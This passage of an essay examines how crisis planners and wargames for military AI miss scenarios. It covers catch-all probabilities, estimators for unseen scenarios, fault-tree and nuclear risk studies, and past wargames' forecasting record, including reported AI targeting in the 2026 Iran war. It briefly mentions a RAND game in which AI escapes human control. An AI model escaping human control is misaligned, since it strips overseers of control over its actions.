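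De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* gives the most thorough defence of this approach. On de Canson's view, a person who notices a new possibility draws a finer distinction within the existing set of possibilities rather than enlarging it. The intelligence officer could have begun with 60 percent for an attack, 20 percent for an exercise and 20 percent for something else. Thinking of the third country would then split the last category, perhaps into 15 percent for the third country and 5 percent for whatever remains. The estimates for attack and exercise could stay the same.

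Critics ask where the original 20 percent comes from. De Canson quotes the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon on the "utter intractability" of a catch-all's probability. This probability is hard to estimate because people normally judge a hypothesis by how well its predictions fit the evidence, and a catch-all makes no definite predictions.

De Canson replies that people often know something useful about possibilities they cannot describe. For example, someone who has heard only of novels and poetry collections might receive a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental literature. They have good reason to expect a book that is neither. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed also has reason to doubt the current ones. Nor does a familiar name guarantee understanding. A person with no training in physics understands "quantum gravity" hardly better than "some other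 theory", yet nobody objects to giving the named theory a probability.

These examples show that a catch-all can have a reasonable probability when there is a track record to base it on. They help less when there is hardly any record, as with crises caused by military AI.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the category "everything else" makes sense to the person using it. They argue that understanding it requires some grasp of everything, which that person lacks. But according to de Canson, they accept a "subjective catch-all" in their book *Beyond Uncertainty* for people who expect to discover new possibilities, and a crisis planner who takes Schelling seriously is one of them. For planning purposes, the two sides therefore disagree less than their theories suggest.

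The reply from broad categories is therefore partly right. It lets a government reason about all possible crises at once, and it keeps people from dividing 100 percent among only the scenarios they have thought of, a common mistake that makes each one look more likely than it is. The officer who ignored the missing 20 percent put the chance of an attack at 75 percent instead of 60. If standing orders were to fire when an attack seemed at least 70 percent likely, they would require firing at the officer's estimate but not at the correct one.

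Some precautions also work for a whole category of incidents. Kahl suggests that the United States and China agree on standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform causes unintended effects. The two governments could agree on these procedures without knowing in advance what the effects would be.

But nobody can play a catch-all scenario. If an organiser announces that something not on the list has happened, the players will ask what the screens show, who is hurt and what the other government wants. Any answer turns the catch-all into one specific scenario and leaves the rest unexplored. Without such details, players can't find the point when a phone call would have stopped the crisis, and analysts can't say which warning signs to look for.

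Three categories may cover everything, but adding the detail back brings back the original problem. If ten yes-or-no facts would affect what a minister should do, such as whether anyone has died or whether the other side's leader can be reached, each category contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. Listing them all also requires someone to have thought of all ten facts.

A catch-all does not protect the estimates outside it from revision either. The software that never answers radio calls is a detail of the exercise rather than a separate explanation, so an officer who had set aside 20 percent for "something else" would still have had to revise the chances of an attack and an exercise after thinking of that software.

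To compare the catch-all with other risks, a government needs a figure for its seriousness as well as its probability. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they cannot now imagine, and derive the value these people place on such consequences from their choices. That value reflects how much a person fears or welcomes the unknown, but does not measure the danger. Two ministers could agree that there is a 20 percent chance of something not on the list and still disagree about how much money to set aside for it, and they could not settle this by examining the category more closely.

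## Can we estimate how much has been left out?

The two ministers simply agreed on the 20 percent figure. A government would prefer to calculate the figure from the scenarios and games it already has, and other fields offer several ways to try. The most obvious is to compare the number of scenarios analysts have written with the number they could write.

### Counting the paths in Sisson's scheme

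Sisson lists the options at each phase of a crisis, which makes such a count possible. Besides the seven sources, she gives three examples of AI platforms (surveillance, command and control, and cyber), four kinds of harm and three kinds of response. Picking one item from each list gives 7 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 252 paths. If each response can start another crisis of the same form, there are 252 × 252 = 63,504 two-round paths. A government that has written 25 one-round scenarios would have covered about 10 percent of the one-round paths and none of the two-round paths.

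Some of the 252 combinations are impossible or trivial, so we can't conclude that the government has missed 90 percent of the danger. An unarmed surveillance system, for example, cannot bomb anything. In a trivial case, a solar storm confuses a surveillance drone, the drone crashes and burns a few trees, and the country where it crashed puts out the fire. Many of the two-round paths also make little sense, because a state that only repairs damage at home gives its rival nothing to respond to. Without those paths, 168 × 252 = 42,336 remain.

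In other ways the count is too low. One strike can kill civilians and wreck a power station, and allowing every combination of the four harms raises the count from 252 to 945. Even then, one of the 945 combinations can describe either the loss of a patrol boat or the loss of a missile-warning radar, which a president would treat very differently. The count also leaves out anything that isn't on the lists, such as the two alert systems that provoke each other or a crisis in which an ally of the injured state retaliates first.

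The total also depends on how the analyst divides the categories. Splitting "cyber" into attack and defence raises it from 252 paths to 336, although nothing in the world has changed. The grid is more useful as a checklist. If none of the 25 scenarios involves a failure in command and control, for instance, the organisers can ask whether they had a good reason to leave it out.

### What omissions do to a ranking

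In Sisson's scenario counting, the error in the weights depends less on how many scenarios are missing than on where they are missing. In this invented example, analysts have found 25 of the 50 scenarios that are possible:

| System | Scenarios foreseen | Weight | Scenarios possible | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 12 | 48% | 15 | 30% |
| Command and control | 8 | 32% | 10 | 20% |
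| Cyber | 5 | 20% | 25 | 50% |

A government using the first set of weights would deal with cyber systems last, although its own method should put them first. If the numbers of possible scenarios had been 24, 16 and 10, the analysts would also have missed 25, but their weights would have been exactly right because they would have found half the scenarios in each category.

The gaps are probably uneven, because people judge something as frequent when examples come to mind easily, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that Americans thought accidents killed as many people as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. The two newspapers the researchers checked had printed more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Crisis planners have a similar problem. False missile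 warnings from the Cold War are well documented in published work, while governments keep most of their cyber operations secret, so a planner will probably find it easier to write a fifteenth scenario about a warning system than a sixth about a cyber tool.

The ranking is also fragile. If the analysts had missed nothing in the other two categories, eight more cyber scenarios would be enough to move cyber from last place to first. Real analysts have only the left half of the table, so they need a way to estimate the right half.

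### Estimating the unseen from repeated runs

One statistical method is the Good-Turing estimator, named after Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before.

Suppose 40 teams each play the same crisis game once, and analysts sort the runs into types of path. Some types occur many times, but 12 occur only once. The estimated chance that a forty-first run will produce a new type is 12/40, or 30 percent.

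To see why, we can set aside one of the 40 runs and pretend it has not happened yet. Its path would be new only if none of the other 39 runs took the same type of path. That is true of 12 of the 40 runs, and the forty-first run is in almost the same position as the one set aside.

The 30 percent is the chance that the next run will produce a new type, and we can't work out from it how many types are missing. It could be spread over thirty types that each turn up once in 100 runs, or over three thousand that each turn up once in 10,000. Another 40 runs of the same kind would reveal at most about 12 new types on average, and probably fewer, because the chance of finding a new type falls each time one is found.

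The estimate is valid only if the runs are independent and come from the same process, with the same script and the same sort of players. It isn't valid if the designers change the script between runs, as RAND did with Robot Insurgency, or if players have heard from a colleague how the game ends. Forty is also a small sample, and the estimate could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low. Few games with human players run even that often, though the naval game near Taiwan, with 48 teams, is one exception.

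The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If analysts record the exact minute of every telephone call, no two runs will match and the estimate will be 100 percent. If they record only whether war broke out, both outcomes will soon appear several times and the estimate will be zero. Analysts therefore have to choose categories before play starts, based on what matters for the decision. A sensible rule would be to treat two paths as different types if different safeguards would have stopped them.

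### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching more. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates how much of the population they caught the first time. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on lists of scenarios.

Two teams work separately. Team A lists 30 crisis paths and Team B lists 24, with 12 paths on both lists. Team B has therefore found 12 of Team A's 30 paths, or 40 percent. If it has also found 40 percent of all paths, there are 24/0.4 = 60 in total. Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42, which would leave 18 on neither list. Even under ideal conditions, the estimate of 60 would have a standard error of about nine.

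The calculation requires that both teams search the same fixed set of paths and that an analyst can tell when two descriptions refer to the same path. If the analyst recognises only 8 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 60 to 90. The teams also have to work independently, meaning a path on Team A's list is no more likely than any other to be on Team B's.

Similar training breaks this last condition. Imagine that there are really 100 paths, of which 40 are familiar from staff college and 60 are not. Both teams find the familiar ones much more easily:

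| On average | Familiar paths (40) | Unfamiliar paths (60) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A finds | 24 (60%) | 6 (10%) | 30 |
| Team B finds | 19.2 (48%) | 4.8 (8%) | 24 |
| Both find | 11.5 | 0.5 | 12 |

The two lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the estimate is still 60, but the teams have now missed 58 paths instead of 18. Nothing in the lists would reveal the error, because their large overlap on familiar paths makes each team's search look more thorough than it was. Adding a thousand paths that neither team could think of would not change the estimate.

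Teams with very different specialities can produce the opposite error. If engineers list software faults and diplomats list misread signals, their lists will overlap little and the estimate will be too high. But for two teams of officers from the same staff college, it is safer to treat 60 as a minimum.

A third team could test the estimate if its members find unfamiliar paths as easily as familiar ones. If the total is 60, the first two teams have found 70 percent of the paths, so about 70 percent of the third team's list should already be on theirs. If the total is 100, only about 42 percent should be. Such a team may be hard to recruit, but even an imperfect one with a different background would give some warning if 60 is too low.

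### What people leave to "all other problems"

These methods take many runs or several teams. It would be much easier to show experts the list and ask how much of the danger it leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people could do this for a more ordinary failure, a car that will not start.

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. A group of 93 students saw a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two smaller groups did the same with trees from which the researchers had removed three of the six named branches. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover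 all possibilities.

If people noticed what was missing, they would move its share to "all other problems". The 93 students who saw the full tree gave 39 percent of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8 percent to "all other problems". A group that saw the tree without those three branches should have given the last category about 46.8 percent, but gave it 14 percent. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and compared those who saw a pruned tree with 13 who saw the full one.

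| Who saw a pruned tree | Branches removed | Expected share for "other" | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches that people could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43 percent among the students. A second study replicated these findings and, more worryingly, found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures of all kinds were less likely. A short list of crisis scenarios might similarly make crises in general seem rarer.

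Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which is a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16 percent for the students who saw the same pruned tree. The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance, but expertise may help somewhat.

The expected shares come from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, not from the true causes of starting failures, and those people may have given too much to the named branches. The experiment therefore shows that the groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth. The inconsistency alone is a problem for planners, because the share that experts leave for "something else" depends heavily on how many items are listed above it.

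Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also start from the observation that people do not transfer the full probability of pruned branches, and test three explanations for it. The first is availability, where causes omitted from the diagram don't come to mind. The second is ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs in. If a driver thinks of a corroded cable and files it under "battery", the battery's share grows for a good reason. The third is credibility, since people may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important causes.

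Each explanation would require a different remedy. If experts cannot think of the missing scenarios, they need help imagining them. If the categories are ambiguous, they need to be clearer. If the list's credibility is the cause, a ministry should avoid presenting it as authoritative. The credibility explanation also makes the low figures look more reasonable, because a competent author usually does list the main causes of a breakdown. That reasoning is weaker for military AI, where the author has hardly any breakdowns to learn from.

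Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when they saw it split into two. Scenario counting has the same weakness, because a category gains weight whenever someone describes one of its scenarios as two.

These results don't justify a correction factor, such as tripling the share crisis experts give to "other". The students' answers were too low by different proportions for the two pruned trees, and errors about cars may differ from errors about crises. Every week, mechanics see cars that won't start and find out what was wrong. Crisis planners rarely get such feedback, so there is little reason to expect them to do better than mechanics.

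### Known and unknown gaps in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have faced this problem for half a century. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators to estimate how often a reactor's core would suffer damage. The American government published a pioneering one, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. According to Slovic and colleagues, a review committee concluded three years later that the study's margins of error were certainly too narrow, but it could not work out by how much.

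The Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shows how an assessment can include every part of a system and still be wrong. The reactor had five emergency cooling systems. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, all five would fail together once in 10 billion times. But their control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five systems.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now calls such gaps "completeness uncertainty". *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) defines this as uncertainty from contributors to risk that the model leaves out, and separates it from uncertainty about the numbers in the model and about the choice of model. It also distinguishes known gaps from unknown ones and treats the two very differently.

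A known gap is something that analysts deliberately omit, such as fires caused by earthquakes. The plant's operator can add it to the model or try to show that it does not matter. One way to show this is a bounding analysis, in which the operator checks whether the combined likelihood and consequences of the worst credible outcome would noticeably change the estimated risk. If the operator can't justify the omission, the commission's staff will probably reject an application that relies on the assessment.

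None of this works for an unknown gap, because nobody can bound the effect of something they have not identified. Drouin and colleagues do not try to quantify such gaps and leave them to other methods, such as safety margins. The commission also relies on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that if one fails in a way the analysts missed, the others may still stop the failure. A notice in the Federal Register (2018) announced that the commission had expanded its guidance on assessing those layers.

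Some engineers do want to estimate how much risk an assessment has missed. In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) argue that standard assessments systematically underestimate risk because they treat the known causes of failure as the only ones. Dezfuli works at NASA, whose early assessments of the Space Shuttle identified only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent. The losses of Challenger and Columbia both involved interactions between parts that engineers had not fully appreciated. On Columbia, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank punctured the wing.

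They propose adding "unknown causes" to the fault tree as an event in its own right. Its probability comes from comparing the analysts' calculation with a broader judgement about the whole system:

unknown = (total − known) / (1 − known)

They note that even the best launch vehicles have historically failed about once in 200 launches, so it is reasonable to doubt that a new one will fail less than once in 500. Suppose engineers add up the known causes of failure for a new rocket and get a probability of 1 in 2,000 per launch. If the true total is 1 in 500, the formula gives unknown causes a probability of about 0.15 percent per launch, three times that of all the known causes together.

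The calculation assumes that known and unknown causes are independent. It also depends entirely on the total risk, which in this example comes from the record of earlier rockets. Everett and Dezfuli consider this a minor restriction because, in their view, someone with no belief about the total risk has no grounds even to suspect that unknown causes exist. That seems too strong, since Schelling's argument gives a crisis planner reason to suspect gaps without any idea of how often crises occur.

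Military AI has no record like that of earlier rockets, so a government that used the formula would have to guess the total, and the result would only restate that guess. Bounding analysis has a similar problem. The worst credible outcome of many omitted scenarios is a war between nuclear powers, which an analyst could call negligible only by showing that it is extremely improbable.

### When the estimate reaches zero

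The invented border game has only 12 possible paths. If enough teams play it, every path will occur at least twice. No type will then be unique to one run, so the Good-Turing estimate will be zero. If two teams each list all 12 paths, capture-recapture will give a total of 12 × 12/12 = 12, with nothing missing.

Both answers are correct for the game, but the menu leaves out the radio call across the border, which a real commander might make first. The estimates measure only what a particular combination of players, rules and categories would still produce if the organisers kept going, so they do not show how many kinds of crisis are possible on a real border.

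The 30 percent from the 40 runs is the chance that one more team, starting from the same scripted event, will do something new, so the ministers could not use it as the probability of "something not on the list" in a real crisis. That probability could be higher if the crisis starts with an event that nobody has scripted, or lower if real officials are more predictable than the people playing them.

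The figure is more useful for planning the next month of an exercise programme. At 30 percent, more runs of the same game are likely to find something new. At 2 percent, the organisers would probably learn more by changing the players, the script or the menu of options. A high estimate is good evidence that the list is incomplete, but a low one may only mean that everyone involved has run out of ideas.

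## Have past exercises foreseen real crises?

To find out whether a game resembles the world, researchers have to compare old exercises with what happened later. Stories about exercises that came true are easy to find, so the comparison needs some rules. Four questions make it reasonably fair:

- Did someone write the path down before the event?
- How specific was it?
- How many other paths did the same people describe?
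- Did anyone act on it?

A written record matters because people easily convince themselves after an event that they expected it. Specific forecasts deserve more credit because they are easier to get wrong. "Iran will mine the strait within a week" is a riskier forecast than "Iran will retaliate," which is almost safe. The number of other scenarios a team described also matters, because a team that describes a hundred different wars will probably get one right.

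The same problem arises across teams. Suppose 50 teams each publish one scenario, and each scenario has a 5 percent chance of closely matching the next war. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Journalists will write about that one and not the other 49. Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (2026), for example, is about an American exercise from 2002 that cost $250 million. Even a close resemblance doesn't show how many other exercises from the same 24 years depicted something different.

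Warnings that governments act on create the opposite error. In late 2011 Iran threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. President Obama secretly warned Iran's supreme leader of a severe military response, and Iran backed down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026). If an exercise that autumn had ended with the strait closed, it would now look like a false alarm, even if it had prompted Obama's warning. But the claim that a warning prevented a crisis can excuse any failed forecast, so anyone who makes it should be able to say who acted on the warning and what they changed.

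Proud Prophet, an American wargame from 1983, comes close to meeting that standard. It ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, and Rautenbach writes that it shocked the participants and helped move American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. Nobody can score it as a forecast, because the war it began with never happened. Its importance lies in its influence, but that doesn't show it was accurate, since officials can learn a false lesson from a shocking game as easily as a true one.

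### The Pacific and Vietnam

The most famous tribute to wargames comes from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. According to the historian Craig Symonds in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*, Nimitz claimed that the Naval War College's games had anticipated every event of the war "at some level" except the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships. In a longer version on the quotation site Quotewise, he says the war had been played "by so many people and in so many different ways" that nothing except the kamikaze attacks surprised him.

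The remark is weak evidence of foresight. Nimitz was looking back, "at some level" is an easy standard to meet, and with so many versions of the war on file, one of them was likely to resemble almost anything that happened. The war also began with the attack on Pearl Harbor, which caught American commanders unprepared. If an earlier game did include such an attack, playing it once was not enough to make them expect it.

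Years of games with many players had not produced kamikaze attacks, perhaps because the American officers playing Japan would not have considered ordering them.

A stronger case is a 1964 game about Vietnam from the Pentagon's SIGMA series. General Earle Wheeler, then the Army's chief of staff, led the team playing North Vietnam. When the American team bombed the North, Wheeler's team sent more troops into the South. The game ended with the bombing still under way and South Vietnam worse off than ever, according to Robert Johnson, a former State Department official quoted in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. Johnson had led a task force in the larger study that included the game. That study also predicted growing opposition in the United States.

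This forecast was specific enough that events could have proved it wrong, and some of it was written down before the United States escalated the war. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a game director wrote in 1964 that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment the South could then deliver by air and commando raids. The forecast also contradicted the policy under discussion, which was based on the assumption that bombing would persuade Hanoi to give up, but President Johnson escalated anyway. The study remained a closely guarded secret during the 1964 election campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

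The game was not quite an independent test, however, because the study's committee had doubted the bombing theory from the start. The Hoover Institution also credits the SIGMA games with predicting the dates when the United States would begin bombing and land Marines at Da Nang. But the players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, so officials were partly forecasting their own decisions, which was easier than judging how Hanoi would react.

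### Two games about Ukraine

In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Marine Corps University ran a four-day wargame about the opening of such an invasion. *The Wargame Before the War*, written for War on the Rocks by three people involved in the game, compares it with the real war on its fifth day. The Russian players attacked along much the same routes as the real army and, like it, advanced fastest out of Crimea. The number of air and missile strikes in the first 24 hours was also almost the same.

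Those strikes did far more damage to Ukraine's air force in the game than in the war. The Russian players aimed them at Ukraine's air force and air defences, and had nearly destroyed the air force by the third day of the game. In the war, Russia spread its strikes over many kinds of target, and Ukraine was reportedly still flying more than 30 sorties a day on the fifth day.

The game took place before the invasion, but its organisers judged its accuracy themselves and published the comparison afterwards. They also give credit for events that the players only discussed, so a group that talks through many possibilities can score as well as one that forecasts accurately.

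Other games from the same period were misleading. On 3 February General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, warned that Russia could overrun Ukraine in 72 hours. Pentagon-sponsored games partly informed that prediction, according to *War games* (Tollast, 2022). These games were at least a partial failure if the Marine Corps game is judged a success.

RAND later reviewed its own games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the real Russian force was less well trained and equipped than expected and had supply problems from very early in the war. The comparison is imperfect because the games assumed that Moscow would prepare more seriously to fight NATO. Still, a series of games can share one mistaken assumption about how well an army fights.

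The Marine Corps team played again about a month into the war and published a forecast for the next year, which is a cleaner test. According to Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* (2022), the players expected that Russia would fail to capture Kyiv or Odesa and that Ukraine would be unable to retake its lost territory. They were right about Russia, but by November 2022 Ukraine had recaptured most of the occupied Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson.

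The organisers at first assumed that Russia would gradually wear Ukraine down and occupy the whole country, but playing out the war changed their minds. The game improved their forecast without making it accurate, which may be a realistic standard for a good exercise.

### Kesten Green's experiments

Famous cases can't show whether games forecast better than other methods, because that requires trying several methods on the same conflicts. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then in New Zealand, ran such a comparison using disguised descriptions of real disputes.

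Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared how well three groups forecast the decisions made in six conflicts. The first group, mostly students, read a description and picked the most likely decision from a list. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, did the same. People in the third group, again mostly students, each took a role, met the other parties and negotiated, and Green treated the decision they reached as their forecast. On average, the role-players were right 64 percent of the time, the game theorists 37 percent and the first group 28 percent.

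Some commentators, including Erev and colleagues, suggested that the conflicts might not have suited game theory. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had chosen for their own predictions. Green also dropped a case in which one party was absent. The percentages of correct forecasts were:

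| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists against their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in a steel plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
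| Iraq and Syria over river water, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The role-players did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 256 (½⁸). The role-players' most common answer was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Experts with less than five years in the field were right 38 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those with five years or more.

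Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, remarks that forecasting studies seldom find improvements this large. He is not a neutral judge, since he collected the role-play results for four of the original six conflicts. Other commentators were less convinced. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a summary of the debate, reports Bolton's argument that designing a role-play itself requires some game theory. If he is right, game theory deserves some credit for the role-players' forecasts, but those forecasts are still the better ones to use.

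A more serious objection is that Green tested game theorists rather than game theory itself. Only 21 of the 558 experts invited to the first study took part, and Green found no evidence that those 21 had built formal models.

There is less evidence on military crises than the averages suggest, because only the water dispute was between governments preparing for war. Nine of ten role-plays and six of eight game theorists predicted its outcome correctly, a difference that chance could easily explain.

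The lists of answers are an even bigger limitation. Every list included an option that Green counted as the real decision, and six of the eight lists were compiled after the conflict had ended. The experiments therefore measure how well people choose from a list known to contain the answer, but crisis planners have no such list. Green acknowledges the problem and calls for tests on unresolved conflicts. Without such tests, the results are a good reason to act out a crisis instead of predicting its outcome without role-play, but they do not show that role-players will think of a possibility everyone else has missed.

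A good forecast helps only if people believe it. Green describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their competitors in a new market. The role-played behaviour contradicted the executives' beliefs so strongly that they ignored it. One of the company's managers later said the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

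### The Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and within days Iran had halted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Dennis Ross, a former Obama official, told reporters that American games about a war with Iran had focused on the strait "every single time". His account is also a recollection, but it can be checked against published records.

*Osiraq Redux* (Pollack, 2010) describes a Brookings game from December 2009 in which an Israeli strike destroyed Iran's nuclear programme. The American experts playing Iran fired missiles at Saudi Arabia and began mining the Strait of Hormuz. The organisers thought the real regime was likely to be far less aggressive, or at least to wait longer before taking such steps. In a second Brookings game, in September 2012, a different crisis led to an American missile strike on an Iranian base, and the Iranian team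 again laid mines. *A Series of Unfortunate Events* (Pollack, 2012) reports that the players thought their government had threatened to do this so often that it would look weak if it did nothing.

These records do well on the fair test because Pollack published them years in advance, they specify the place and the provocation, and different scenarios led to the same move. Goldenberg (2026), in *I Wargamed Iran for Obama. This Is the Worst-Case Scenario*, reports similar results from 15 years of exercises, but says they are not meant to predict the future with certainty. The games were not fully independent, since the players came from a small circle of American specialists, and Iran had been announcing its intentions for two decades.

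A 2007 Heritage Foundation game is a weaker example. The Washington Examiner's *He war gamed an Iranian blockade of the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) credits it with "uncanny foresight" because the strait closed on the sixth day of the game. But Heritage wanted to study the economic effects of a closure, so it assumed the closure rather than predicting it. In the same scenario, Iran tests a nuclear weapon before the American bombing starts, but no such test preceded the 2026 war.

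Also in 2007, energy experts working with SAFE, an American non-profit, considered modelling a full closure of the Strait of Hormuz. "The idea was laughed out of the room," one of them recalls in Axios' *A closed Strait of Hormuz was once unthinkable* (2026). A 2022 task force on strategic oil reserves also left it out, partly because it had never happened and partly because the response would have been too big for the International Energy Agency to coordinate. The agency says its emergency planning has long considered the risk. A former member of the task force told Axios that military planners had studied conflict in the strait extensively, but usually separately from energy planners and economists.

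The military games also got an important detail wrong. Most analysts expected Iran to close the strait with mines, which would have stopped its own oil tankers as well. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had called a closure "economic suicide" for that kind of reason. Iran instead relied mainly on missiles and cheap drones, which it could aim at other countries' ships, and its own oil kept moving for weeks until the United States imposed a counter-blockade. The games were right if judged only on whether Iran would close the strait. But the choice of weapon made the closure economically bearable for Iran, and a navy that had prepared mainly for mines would have been poorly prepared for missiles and drones.

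Some of that error may have arisen because people acted on the warning. The White House says American forces destroyed more than 40 mine-laying vessels, which could be one reason why Iran used fewer mines than expected.

The games were less accurate about the United States. *Serious Play* (White 2010) compares the 2009 Brookings game with two others held that month, at Harvard and Tel Aviv universities, and finds that the American side was unwilling to attack Iran in all three. In the Brookings game, the American team turned towards force only after the mining began. In 2026 the American president started the war and called for the fall of Iran's government. Former officials who play an American president may assume that the president would think as they do.

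### AI in the conflicts of 2025 and 2026

AI has no role in any of these accounts of Iran games, so the games' record is weak evidence about whether exercises can foresee an AI-driven crisis. Two recent conflicts are a more direct test, though a very small one.

*The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, describes two uses of AI in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. After Indian strikes on 10 May, a forged recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. An Indian officer also acknowledged using an AI targeting system and claimed it was 94 percent accurate.

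Nazir and Imtiaz argue that such forgeries could easily have prolonged the conflict. That is possible, but they do not identify any decision either government made because of a forgery. They also infer from the officer's figure that one strike in seventeen may be wrong. This does not follow, because that share also depends on how rare the targets are and on who checks the results. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are missile launchers and the system classifies 94 percent of each kind correctly. It will flag 94 launchers and 594 other vehicles, so about six of every seven alerts will be false. Careful human checks could still keep wrong strikes well below one in seventeen.

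Most exercises published before this conflict gave AI a different role from the one it had here. RAND's 2020 game was about autonomous weapons, and CSIS's 2023 game was about estimates of a rival's AI. Pakistan appears in one of the four worlds that the Institute for Security and Technology presented a month before the fighting, but as a country that builds AI into its nuclear command, not as the target of a forged alert. Kahl's warning about synthetic media in crisis communications appeared six months after the fighting.

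The worst known incident of the Iran war happened on its first day, when an American missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported that the building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, and that American officers had determined the target's coordinates from outdated intelligence.

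AI's role is much less certain. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Anthropic's Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven system, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. A Bloomberg investigation found that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. But the Pentagon has not released its report, and there is no public evidence that AI suggested the school as a target.

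News reports also differ on the human failure. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), in The New Arab, says three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated alerts about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The Los Angeles Times, as cited by The Decoder, reports that computer systems did not share information and that investigators say an analyst's note about changes at the site was missed. Officials went ahead despite warnings in the first account, but may never have received the warning in the second. Both accounts could be true of different warnings, and either failure could have happened without AI. To show that AI made the difference, investigators would have to establish that it proposed the target, or that officers would have checked the file if software had not given them so many others to handle.

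Sisson's scheme, published three months before the strike, covers this kind of event only in outline. It includes harm to civilians and errors in AI models, but old intelligence would mislead even a model that worked perfectly. The published games resemble it less. AI controls a ship's defences in the naval game set near Taiwan in 2026, and it escapes human control in Robot Insurgency. None of the games involves an old database entry passing through a fast targeting process without anyone checking it.

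The closest earlier warning came from a real war. In August 2025 Rautenbach pointed to Lavender, an AI system that generated target lists for the Israeli military in Gaza. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers had said that people sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds verifying a target, although their testimony remains largely unverified. Rautenbach worried that human control was eroding in this way, but did not describe a strike based on outdated records. A classified exercise may have come closer to what happened at Minab, but outsiders can't check.

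## How can an exercise be made to miss less?

People who maintain target lists could probably have described the ordinary danger of an outdated database entry years before the strike on Minab, if someone writing scenarios had asked them. No method can list the futures that nobody has imagined, but many gaps have simpler causes. Sometimes the person who knew about a danger did not take part, and sometimes a player found the danger but the organisers removed it from the exercise.

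### When organisers overrule a player

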